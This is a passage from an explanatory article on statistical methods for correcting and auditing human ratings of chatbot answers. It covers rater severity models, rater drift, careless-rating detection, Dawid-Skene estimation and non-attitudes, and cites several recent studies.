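| Rater | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (−0.5) | 1% | 8% | 35% | 57% | 3.48 |
| Severe (0.5) | 6% | 26% | 43% | 26% | 2.88 |

When raters only accept or reject, there is one threshold, and the correction for the three chatbots fits on a few lines, if each chatbot's answers are all equally good:

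1. On chatbot C, the lenient rater's log-odds of accepting an answer are ln(73/27) = 0.99 and the severe rater's are −0.99. The raters therefore differ by 1.99 logits before rounding.
2. On chatbot A, the lenient rater's log-odds are ln(82/18) = 1.52. For the severe rater they would be 1.52 − 1.99 = −0.47, which means accepting about 38 answers in 100.
3. The severe rater accepted 50 of B's answers, so B now ranks above A.

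The correction is uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the gap between the raters. B's lead is 0.47 logits with a standard error of about 0.46, which is too uncertain to conclude that B is the better chatbot, and A's 32-point lead in the raw figures was not evidence that A is better.

In a pairwise comparison the same rater judges both answers, so in the Bradley-Terry model rater $j$'s severity $\rho_j$ cancels: $(\theta_A - \rho_j) - (\theta_B - \rho_j) = \theta_A - \theta_B$. It doesn't cancel if the rater is stricter with some kinds of answer than with others.

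### A correction applied to AI summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources of summaries, including language models trained in different ways, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

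Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale, while most of the others gave many 7s. The team used a version of the model with separate thresholds for each rater, which can detect a tendency to give middle scores as well as severity.

In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first, a model trained on human-written news summaries second, and one trained with human feedback third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because severe raters had scored the model that ranked first after the correction.

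Severity may not explain the whole change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The third-placed model also rose to second in a simpler analysis that converted scores to logits without correcting for raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model to each source because they couldn't estimate a joint one. Each fit sets its own zero point, and the paper doesn't describe any step to align the 19 scales. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

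### What the correction assumes

The most important assumption is that raters overlap, meaning that they judge some of the same outputs. Suppose one group of raters judges only chatbot A and another judges only chatbot B. Adding 1 to the severity of each rater in the first group and 1 to the quality of each answer they rated leaves every predicted rating unchanged, so no amount of data from this design can show whether A is good or its raters are lenient. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output, with raters spread across outputs so that shared outputs link all the raters. Assigning outputs to raters at random also helps, because differences between raters' averages then mostly reflect the raters rather than the outputs.

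The model also assumes that all the scores measure one quality, $\theta_n$. The summary data support this, since scores on the four scales tended to rise and fall together (their internal consistency averaged 0.85, where 1 is the maximum). However, raters whose overall impression influences every score would produce the same result even if coverage and accuracy were separate qualities. Finally, the basic model assumes that each rater's severity stays the same across all outputs and throughout the project.

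### Drift within a rater

A rater's standards can change during a project. After two hundred weak answers, a mediocre one may look good, and a tired rater may stop checking facts. Kraus and Kroll (2025) warn in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that long or complex tasks lead to errors from fatigue, and advise splitting the work into small chunks. If raters score chatbot A in the morning and B in the afternoon, and are half a logit stricter in the afternoon, B will look half a logit worse as a result. Mixing the chatbots' answers in random order prevents this bias. Repeating some items in each session lets a researcher estimate severity for each period.

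Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to audit preference data for one kind of drift. They define a "rater state shift" as a lasting, systematic change in a rater's condition, including mood and attention, that occurs during the work and is partly caused by working conditions. The shift becomes a "rater state confound" when the recorded preference reflects that condition instead of a stable judgement of the answers. They call it "correlated rater state bias" when raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material shift together.

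Suppose raters make a fraction $f$ of all comparisons in a shifted state, and that this state raises the chance of preferring a certain kind of answer by $\delta$. The overall preference for that kind of answer then rises by $f\delta$. With $f$ = 0.20 and $\delta$ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits these votes exactly would score the favored answer 0.12 higher than its rival. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

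Correlation between raters can also make any estimate of their average shift much less precise, although the shift itself stays the same. If 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction for grouped data divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters.

These values are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material for long hours with little support. There is much less evidence of strain among people who compare chatbot answers, and none that it has changed the training data of any particular model.

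Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mainly hypothesize that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and are slower to suggest help. Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that AI companies keep private. The other four predictions concern the models, for example that the pattern will be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual questions. A model's outputs alone can't show that strained raters caused the pattern, because its developer might have wanted a warm chatbot. The proposed pilot study would only test whether software can measure the pattern reliably. If raters' preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

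### Two readings of "helpful"

Two raters can be equally severe, perfectly consistent and still answer different questions. Suppose one takes "helpful" to mean easy to act on, and the other takes it to mean thorough:

| What the rater means by "helpful" | Short, direct answers | Long, detailed answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to act on | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Thorough | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A severity correction changes nothing here, because each rater's mean score is 4. Averaging the two raters' scores gives every answer a 4, although both raters see a clear difference between the two kinds of answer.

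In educational testing, "differential item functioning" means that a test question (an "item" in that field) is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. A math problem about cricket, for example, may favor students who know the game. For raters, a researcher can detect the equivalent by adding an interaction to the Rasch model:

$$\ln \frac{P_{njk}}{P_{nj(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \rho_j - \tau_k - \mu_{jg}$$

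The new term, $\mu_{jg}$, is the extra severity of rater $j$ toward outputs of type $g$ or on criterion $g$. In the example, the first rater's values are negative for short answers and positive for long ones, and the second rater's are the reverse. The method can only detect differences between raters, so it would detect nothing if every rater read "helpful" as "thorough".

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested whether the severity of nine language models varied with the question they were asked. The models answered ten questions about each of a set of social media comments, such as whether it was insulting, dehumanizing or hate speech, and the study placed their ratings on a scale built from the ratings of more than 11,000 people. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, but 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question departed significantly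 from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech and generally less likely to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. A reading of the largest disagreements suggests that the models took the more extreme questions literally and applied the hate speech label broadly.

High agreement can hide a rating scale that isn't working. In the same study, the models' thresholds for the question about violence were out of order, so a higher grade didn't reliably require a more violent comment. Yet Krippendorff's alpha among the models was 0.758.

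People also differ in how they read a question. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that raters of different ages and personalities gave systematically different patterns of answers to a set of questions about hateful content, though the patterns don't show how each group defines hate speech.

### Rating the same data in two ways

The format of the question can also change what people judge. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students rate 720 pairs of chatbot answers twice, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers directly. Each pair had the same two raters in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the students to judge "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

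Agreement between students was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for graded preferences. But a student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. The items that students strongly disagreed on also differed between formats. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets and chance would give roughly 0.10 to 0.15. Small language models labeled the same data, and the set of items they disagreed on had an overlap of less than 0.07 with either human set.

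Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items, and that the two formats may measure different things. The study can't quite establish this, because nobody repeated the same format. With only two raters per item, one careless score can create a dispute, and a second round of single scores might also have produced a rather different list of disputed items. Still, the result shows that a developer shouldn't assume an item is inherently ambiguous just because raters disagree about it in one format.

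### When strictness is a value

Critics can object that these models treat legitimate differences of value as error. One doctor might reject any answer about warfarin that doesn't send the patient to hospital the same day, while another accepts advice to call the clinic in the morning. The models would class the first doctor as severe and remove the effect of that caution from the scores, although many patients might be just as cautious.

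The model doesn't imply that either doctor is wrong. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), which describes the human scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used, requires each rater to be consistent but doesn't require raters to agree, and it predicts that raters of different severity will give different answers. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) uses a Rasch model without assuming any correct labels, and interprets a rater's score as a tendency to apply the label "hate", not as an ability to apply it correctly. Models that estimate each rater's error rate, by contrast, assume a true label.

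The reply is convincing for ranking answers. If the cautious doctor saw only A's answers, removing that doctor's severity makes the comparison with B fairer. But deciding whether an answer is safe enough to release depends on whose standard counts as zero. Software commonly uses the average rater's. Hiring more cautious doctors would then raise the standard even if the answers stayed the same, so someone has to choose the standard and defend it.

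The objection is stronger when raters read the question differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters below the 2.5th or above the 97.5th percentile on each measure so that managers can retrain them. In a large pool, this flags about 5% of raters on each measure even if all of them are doing good work, and it could single out people whose values are merely uncommon.

Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat disagreement between raters depends on the task. When raters count the times a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone has made a mistake. When they identify something that instructions can define fairly well, such as the contents of a photograph, some disagreement is reasonable. When they have to draw on their own beliefs, as in judging whether a text is sexist, disagreement is part of what the project should measure, although some of it will still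 be carelessness. Strict definitions can make raters agree but leave the ratings less valid. They describe a study of television violence that followed detailed rules and, as a result, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A developer could tell raters which of the two meanings of "helpful" to use, or ask them to rate ease of use and thoroughness separately. If the aim is to learn what different people find helpful, the developer should report both sets of scores rather than the average of 4, which describes neither rater's view.

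## Detecting careless ratings

Raters sometimes disagree because one of them didn't read the answers, not because they differ in severity or in how they read the question. A rating is careless if the rater paid too little attention to the item for its content to determine the rating. A careless rating can still be right, since someone who tosses a coin between two answers will pick the better one half the time. A rater can also be careless on one item and attentive on the next.

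Three other kinds of rating can look the same in the data. Take the warfarin question again, where Answer A is safer:

| Kind of rating | What the rater did | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Clicked the left-hand answer without reading either | A or B, depending on the order |
| Honest mistake | Read both, but didn't know that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin | B |
| Minority view | Read both, saw the risk, and still valued B's fuller account of headaches | B |
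| Quick answer to an easy item | Saw A rule out ibuprofen and B recommend it, then stopped reading | A |

If the two answers swapped places, the careless rater would still click the left-hand one, while the other three would click the right-hand one, because the answer they prefer would now be there. A developer normally sees only the click and has to infer the reason for it.

Suppose a share $c$ of ratings are coin tosses and attentive raters prefer A with probability $p$. The share of votes for A is then

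$$(1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

With $p$ = 0.90 and $c$ = 0.20, A gets 82% of the votes instead of 90%, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't correct this. Always clicking on the left has the same effect if the order of the answers is random. If the order isn't random, the habit favors whichever chatbot appears on the left more often.

### Checks hidden among the items

An attention check is an instruction that anyone who reads it can follow, such as choosing "much worse" for a particular pair. It catches people who click through without reading. It also flags people who skip text that looks like boilerplate but read the chatbot's answers properly, and it misses people who scan for the check and ignore everything else. On a five-point scale, someone who clicks at random passes two checks 4% of the time. A conscientious rater who passes each check 95% of the time fails at least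 one of the two about 10% of the time.

A badly designed check can also screen out raters for their opinions. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025) had people compare web apps that AI systems had built from written requests. Every session opened with Wikipedia's front page and a second page that didn't load. Raters had to report that only Wikipedia had appeared, which is a matter of fact, but they also had to score its clarity and ease of use as neutral or better. A careful rater who found the page cluttered would fail, so the scoring requirement tends to remove severe raters.

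A gold item has a known right answer and looks like all the others, so it tests whether raters can do the task as well as whether they are awake. Suppose a project plants ten gold pairs and requires eight right answers:

| Share of gold items the rater gets right on average | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

The share of failing raters who are attentive depends on how common guessing is. If 20% of raters guess and the rest are right 90% of the time, 23% of those who fail are attentive. If only 5% guess, that share rises to 59%, so most of the people the project dismisses were doing the work.

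Gold items need answers that are beyond dispute, so they have to be easy, and passing them is weak evidence of a rater's care on hard pairs. Raters who compare notes can also learn to recognize gold items. When an item has no settled answer, the "right" answer is the developer's opinion. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean thorough could fail a test written by someone who takes it to mean easy to act on.

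Showing a rater the same pair again later, with the two answers in opposite positions, can help detect careless ratings without a known right answer. Someone who always clicks on the left picks a different answer each time, and a guesser picks the same answer half the time. But an attentive rater may also choose differently the second time if the pair is close. If a rater independently has a 95% chance of picking the better answer each time, the two choices match 91% of the time. With a 60% chance, they match only 52% of the time. Repeats therefore identify careless raters only on pairs with a clear winner. They never detect a rater, whether human or AI, who always picks the longer answer.

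### Patterns in a rater's answers

Survey researchers have several indices of careless responding that need no extra questions. The simplest is the longest run of identical answers, which catches people who keep pressing one button. But attentive raters produce runs too. If the outputs in each pair are shown in random order, about 9% of attentive raters will choose the same side at least ten times in a row somewhere in 100 pairs. Runs are even weaker evidence of carelessness when one label is common. If 90% of outputs are safe, a rater who labels everything correctly has a 12% chance of giving 20 "safe" labels in a row from any given starting point.

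A related index is the standard deviation of a rater's scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, it is near zero for someone who gives almost everything a 3 and about 1.4 for someone who clicks at random. A careful rater may also have a low standard deviation if the items are similar in quality. In the audio follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues, many raters gave nearly every item the same score, either because they had stopped listening or because the answers were about equally good.

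When raters score several qualities at once, a developer can check whether related scores move together. Most raters who find an answer more accurate also find it more helpful, while a random clicker's scores show no such link. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to all the scores together:

$$D^2 = (x - m)^\top S^{-1} (x - m)$$

Here $x$ is the list of one rater's scores, $m$ is the list of average scores, and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the scores. A large $D^2$ means that the rater gave an unusual combination of scores. The rater may have clicked at random, but could also be a doctor who finds friendly, well-organized answers dangerous and scores them accordingly.

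### Response time against reading time

The most obvious sign of carelessness is a rating submitted before the rater could have read the text. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used AI judges to estimate how strongly a chatbot's answer supports a claim, and hired online raters to check those estimates. The median item was 340 words long, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. The median rater spent 49 seconds on an item, a pace of over 400 words a minute. Raters finished 71% of the ratings faster than the estimated reading time, and only 45% passed both attention checks. If both figures are shares of ratings, at least 16% of ratings came from people who passed both checks but finished too quickly to have read everything at 250 words a minute.

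The study already had a timer that kept raters on each item for at least a quarter of the estimated reading time, which prevents instant clicks but not skimming.

Skimming also affects what the study can show about AI judges. After filtering, Botas and colleagues tested how well the AI judges and individual raters predicted the consensus of the remaining raters. The correlation was 0.72 for the AI judges and 0.51 for a single person, which they interpret as a sign that the AI is less noisy. But the comparison favors the AI if the individual raters skimmed. On a companion task, where raters judged only the user's prompt and had much less to read, the correlations were 0.82 for the AI judges and 0.77 for a single person, a gap that could be due to chance.

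But reading only part of an answer isn't always careless. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded which words raters looked at. In the study, 300 people each judged ten pairs of chatbot answers, with three people per pair, on a page that blurred all text except a small area around the mouse pointer. Raters skipped an average of 21.71 words in the answer they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose, mostly toward the end. The pointer rested for at least 160 milliseconds on 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. This measure never gets close to 100%, because people read short words without stopping on them.

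Raters who disagreed read almost the same share of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58%), which suggests that reading less did not lead to worse ratings. Those who disagreed did read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. They also went back and forth between the two answers more often, but less often returned to any part of the text.

These results count against treating every fast or partial reading as careless, but agreement is an imperfect measure of quality. Two raters who both stop before a mistake in the last paragraph will agree despite missing it. In the warfarin pair, Answer B mentions blood thinners only at the end. A rater who stopped early would still rightly reject B, but for a slightly mistaken reason. With a different pair, the ending could determine which answer is better. De Langis and colleagues suggest adding comprehension questions about the later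 parts of the answers. The blurred page may also have made people read more deliberately than they normally would.

### Why strong preferences are fast

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence. The running total starts at 0 and drifts toward the option the person prefers at a rate $v$, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person answers when the total reaches $+a$ or $-a$. The rate $v$ stands for how strongly the person prefers one option, and $a$ for how much evidence they want before answering. If the noise has a variance of 1 per minute, the chance of choosing the preferred option and the average decision time in minutes are

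$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

| Rater and pair | $v$ | $a$ | Chooses the preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient rater, close pair | 0.2 | 1.0 | 60% | 59 seconds |
| Patient rater, clear pair | 2.0 | 1.0 | 98% | 29 seconds |
| Hasty rater, close pair | 0.2 | 0.7 | 57% | 29 seconds |

The patient rater facing a clear pair takes as long as the hasty rater facing a close one, but the patient rater's choice is nearly certain, while the hasty rater's is not much better than chance. These figures exclude reading time, so the model applies best once the rater has read enough of both answers to start weighing them. The model may also explain why de Langis and colleagues found slower reading when raters disagreed, since close pairs take longer to judge and produce more disagreement.

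A filter that removes the fastest ratings will remove many clear preferences and keep the close calls, which makes two chatbots look more alike than they are. Comparing a rater's time with other people's times on the same item is safer. A developer can also check whether the rater takes longer over longer texts, because someone who isn't reading has no reason to spend more time on them.

Response times can also add information to a vote. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice in this model is $\tanh(av)$, and dividing it by the average response time gives $v/a$. If a rater always picks A on two pairs, the votes are identical, but the rater has a stronger preference on the pair with the faster choices, provided they were equally patient on both. A hasty rater has a small $a$, so the ratio overstates that rater's preferences.

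### One fast rater in ProactBench

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people want chatbots to offer useful help without being asked. Eight raters compared ordinary replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with replies it wrote after seeing a rubric for such help. Excluding ties, they preferred the rubric version in 115 of 144 comparisons (80%).

The team had preregistered a filter to exclude raters with a median time under 60 seconds per item. It removed one rater, who had a median time of 20 seconds and chose the rubric version in only 4 of 20 comparisons. Without this rater, the preference rate rises to 111 of 124, or 90%.

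Twenty seconds is very little time to read a conversation and two paragraph-length replies, but the choices don't look random. Someone tossing a coin would pick the rubric version about ten times in 20, and would pick it four times or fewer in only 0.6% of cases. Always clicking on the same side would also give about ten, because the order was random. This rater was apparently responding to something in the replies. It may have been a surface feature such as length, which would make the ratings careless in the ordinary sense, but someone who misread the buttons or dislikes unrequested advice could make the same choices.

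Harfi and colleagues report 80% as the main result and 90% as a check on it. Because they set the rule beforehand, they couldn't choose a cut-off to improve the result. Their conclusion holds with either figure, but the ten-point difference comes from a single person.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A developer without gold items can still estimate who is reliable from the pattern of agreement. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater has a fixed set of error rates. Write $\pi^{(r)}_{jk}$ for the probability that rater $r$ answers $k$ when the truth is $j$, and $p_j$ for the share of items whose true label is $j$. If rater $r$ gave item $i$ the label $x_{ir}$, then

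$$P(\text{truth of } i = j) \propto p_j \prod_r \pi^{(r)}_{j,\,x_{ir}}$$

The developer knows neither the true labels nor the raters' error rates, but an estimate of either helps to estimate the other. The method, called expectation-maximization (EM), starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate the error rates, and then uses those rates to update the labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

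Suppose three raters compare two answers on each of ten pairs. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that A and B are equally likely to be better and that each rater has a single accuracy for both labels. All three agree on three pairs. Rater 3 is outvoted on three others, rater 2 on another three, and rater 1 on the last one. One round goes as follows:

1. Take the majority's choice as the provisional truth.
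2. Score the raters against it. Rater 1 matches the majority on 9 of 10 pairs, and raters 2 and 3 each match it on 7.
3. Turn these accuracies into odds. A vote from rater 1 counts for 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from either of the others counts for 0.7/0.3 = 2.33.
4. For each pair, multiply the odds of the raters who voted with the majority and divide by the odds of any who voted against it.

| Pairs | Outvoted rater | Odds that the majority is right | Probability |
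|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 9 × 2.33 × 2.33 = 49 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Rater 3 | 9 × 2.33 / 2.33 = 9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Rater 2 | 9 × 2.33 / 2.33 = 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | Rater 1 | 2.33 × 2.33 / 9 = 0.60 | 0.38 |

On the last pair, the method now favors rater 1's answer over that of the other two, with a probability of 0.62. The next round scores the raters against these probabilities instead of the simple majority. Rater 1's accuracy stays at about 0.90, while the other two raters' accuracy drops from 0.70 to 0.63, so their votes count for less.

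With the full set of error rates, the method can also detect a rater who always answers A. Such a rater answers A whichever output is better, so the vote doesn't change the odds that A is better.

### When the majority misleads the model

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the raters' errors are independent. Suppose raters 2 and 3 never read anything and always pick the longer answer, while rater 1 reads carefully and prefers the shorter answer on four of ten pairs. Raters 2 and 3 form the majority every time, so the model estimates their accuracy at 100% and rater 1's at 60%. Further rounds don't change these estimates, and the only careful rater is mistaken for a careless one.

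Shared habits also make the model too confident. If five raters who are each right 70% of the time answer independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are $2.33^5$, or about 69 to 1. If all five follow the same shortcut, their agreement is no more evidence than one rating, and the odds are only 2.33 to 1.

The method can also fail when all raters are attentive but most are wrong. The equations fit the data equally well if every label is reversed and every accuracy $q$ becomes $1-q$. Starting from the majority vote steers the calculation toward the solution in which most raters are right. If most raters choose the unsafe warfarin answer, those who noticed the danger get low scores, and their votes count for less on other items. A few gold items can prevent this by fixing some of the true labels in advance. When an item has no true label, the method still treats a minority view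 as an error.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, build a similar estimate into the Bradley-Terry model. In their version, rater $r$ makes a real judgement with probability $q_r$ and otherwise tosses a coin:

$$P(r \text{ prefers A}) = q_r\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \frac{1-q_r}{2}$$

They tested it by repeatedly resampling the raters in existing studies and checking how often each method found the top item in a reference ranking. On ratings of compressed images by people who hadn't passed a vision and display check, their model found the top item 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a similar model that treats all raters alike. With screened raters, both models found it at least 98% of the time.

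The benefit was much smaller for text. On HUMAINE, a dataset of over 100,000 chatbot comparisons, the figures were 98.5% and 97.4%, and on the smaller MT-Bench both models were right every time. Even on the unscreened image ratings, the overall order of the items hardly changed. Aczel and Theis worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis and paid for the image study. They note that raters with high estimated quality tend to agree with the final ranking, but this is weak support for the estimates because the model calculates quality from that agreement.

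### Votes from ordinary users

Planting gold items or repeats is impractical when users write their own prompts and vote on the answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of unequal strength. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$. A user with attentiveness $\eta$, from 0 for coin tossing to 1 for full attention, then prefers it with probability

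$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Votes alone can't separate the two unknowns, $\eta$ and $\mu$. A fully attentive user facing a small difference in quality ($\eta$ = 1, $\mu$ = 0.6) and a mostly careless one facing a huge difference ($\eta$ = 0.2, $\mu$ = 1) both choose the stronger model 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen expert labels. With 50 labels and a true value of 0.70, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, which is large compared with the 20-point gap between attentive users and those who choose at random.

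Judging individual users also takes many votes. With $\mu$ = 0.70, a rule that accepts users who chose the stronger model at least 12 times in 20 would accept 25% of users who vote at random and reject 11% of fully attentive users. Someone who prefers the weaker model's style would also count as inattentive.

Public leaderboards face the same problem when they let visitors write a prompt and vote between two anonymous models. Random votes that are spread evenly across the models shrink the gaps between them but don't change their order. Suppose model A beats model B 73% of the time among attentive voters, which is a Bradley-Terry gap of 1. If 30% of all votes are random, A's win rate drops to 66% and the gap to 0.67. Careless votes can change the order if they follow a pattern. For example, if many visitors glance at the answers and pick the longer one, their votes consistently help the wordier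 model.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its verdict. Unlike an ordinary careless rating, this rating depends on the content of the answers. But it is worthless for checking whether an AI judge agrees with people, because the check would compare one AI system with another.

The usual checks may favor raters who copy their answers from a chatbot. A good chatbot will follow the instruction in an attention check, get easy gold items right and give consistent answers to repeated pairs. In the study by Botas and colleagues, the AI judges predicted the consensus of the remaining raters better than a single person did, so a rater who had copied their scores would have looked unusually reliable. If several raters use the same chatbot, they will also share its errors, and the Dawid-Skene method will give them higher accuracy estimates because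 they agree.

In a separate study in *ProactBench*, Harfi and colleagues checked a GPT-5.4 judge against people and excluded raters whose agreement with the judge was close to chance. They report that this rule removed one person and raised the weighted kappa only from 0.48 to 0.50. But the rule uses the judge to decide which people are fit to check it. A rater who copied GPT-5.4's verdicts would have passed easily, while a careful rater who consistently disagreed with it would have been excluded.

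Records of how raters behave are more useful than their answers for detecting careless ratings. Rating software can log when someone copies text, switches windows or pastes in a long explanation, and a developer can look for nearly identical explanations from different raters. But these signs also appear when someone writes in a separate program, uses a translation tool or looks up a fact. On projects that allow web searches, such as HelpSteer3-Preference, leaving the page is a normal part of careful work.

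### The cost of strict filtering

Ortiz and colleagues show how much data a strict filter can remove. They first dropped people who spent less than 12.5 minutes on the survey or completed 20 or more comparisons, which cut the pool from 828 to 404. The Wikipedia test then cut it to 205. (The paper's main text puts recruitment at 282, which doesn't fit these figures.) The filters left 1,071 of the 2,703 comparisons in which both apps had loaded.

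People who failed the test reported that 81% of the apps they saw had loaded, compared with 69% for those who passed. An automated check put the figure at about 74%. Some of those who failed were probably clicking "yes" out of habit. Those who passed may have noticed faults that the automated check missed, but people who are more inclined to answer "no" are also more likely to pass the test.

Such losses are worthwhile only if the filter strengthens the evidence about which chatbot is better. When two chatbots are close in quality, the strength of that evidence is proportional to $(1-c)\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of ratings and $c$ is the share that are coin tosses. A filter that removes all the coin tosses, but also a share $x$ of the attentive ratings, changes this to $\sqrt{(1-c)(1-x)\,n}$, which is larger only if $x$ is smaller than $c$. If 10% of ratings are careless, a filter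 that loses 15% of the attentive ones leaves the developer less sure which chatbot is better, even if it catches every careless rating. By the same reasoning, the filtering in the app study strengthened the evidence only if at least 37% of the original comparisons were coin tosses.

Filtering is easier to justify when the developer wants to know how large a preference is, because random ratings pull every win rate toward 50%, and collecting more ratings doesn't correct this. But the calculation also assumes that the attentive people who fail the check are like those who pass. If they are disproportionately severe raters, fast readers or people with unusual tastes, filtering replaces one bias with another.

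Requiring two signs of carelessness before excluding a rater means losing fewer attentive ones. Suppose a time check and a set of gold items each flag 70% of careless raters and 10% of attentive ones, independently of each other. Excluding people who fail either test removes 91% of the careless raters and 19% of the attentive ones. Excluding only those who fail both removes 49% of the careless raters and 1% of the attentive ones. The remaining careless raters can then be given less weight rather than excluded, as in the model by Aczel and colleagues. In practice the two tests will tend to flag the same people, because a rater who hurries is also more likely to get a gold item wrong, even if they read most answers properly.

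## Attentive ratings with no settled opinion behind them

A rater can read both answers to the end, pass every attention check and still have no opinion about which is better. If two answers to the warfarin question differ only in how urgently they tell the person to see a doctor, a rater without medical training may have no view. The rater must still choose one, and that choice looks like any other preference.

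When a rater has no preference but gives a rating anyway, survey researchers call the rating a non-attitude. With a constructed preference, the rater does prefer one answer, but forms that preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might form a different one tomorrow.

### Voters who answered at random

The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using a study that asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when coin tossing would have produced 10. Answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first answers should have been worse predictors.

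Converse proposed that a share $s$ of voters held a fixed opinion and that everyone else answered at random. The chance that someone takes the same side in two interviews, however far apart, is then

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether housing and electricity should be left to private business. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of voters had a real opinion on it. If $s$ is 0.20, 60% of people take the same side in a given pair of interviews, and 40% do so in all three. But half of that 40% are guessers who gave the same answer each time by chance, so even three matching answers are weak evidence of an opinion.

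The other questions fitted less well, and later critics, including Christopher Achen in 1975, blamed the unstable answers on vague questions rather than absent opinions. Converse had considered this. People who brought up a subject without prompting gave more stable answers to the same question about it, so the wording can't be the whole explanation. But a vague question may also reduce stability most among people with weak opinions.

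### Preferences that depend on how someone asks

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than reporting ones they already had. The main evidence is that questions that should be equivalent often produce systematically different answers. In the classic experiments, people considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

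Most of the reversals go in the same direction, whereas guessing would produce about as many in each. So people are responding to real features of the bets, but the question determines which features they weigh most. The same may happen when a rater prefers answer A in a direct comparison but gives B the higher score, as the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often did.

The political scientist John Zaller applied a similar idea to opinion polls in a 1992 book. He argued that people hold a mixture of considerations about most issues, and that their answer depends on which ones come to mind at the time. Zaller (2012) said that the book's key ideas, including these "top-of-the-head" attitudes, came from studies at least a decade older.

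A single rating can't distinguish a non-attitude or a constructed preference from carelessness or a weak preference. Repeating the item can help:

| Kind of rating | Same pair again, same setting | Same pair after a change of wording or context |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (random clicking) | Choices match half the time | No difference |
| Non-attitude | Choices match half the time | No difference |
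| Constructed preference | Choices usually match | Choices shift in a predictable direction |
| Weak but stable preference | Choices match slightly more than half the time | No difference |

The first two rows are identical because the difference is in what the rater did before clicking. An attentive rater will get pairs with an obvious winner right, while a careless one will guess on those too. The table describes pure cases, so it leaves out raters such as one who has no opinion but would still look consistent because they always pick the longer answer.

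### Looking for non-attitudes in PRISM

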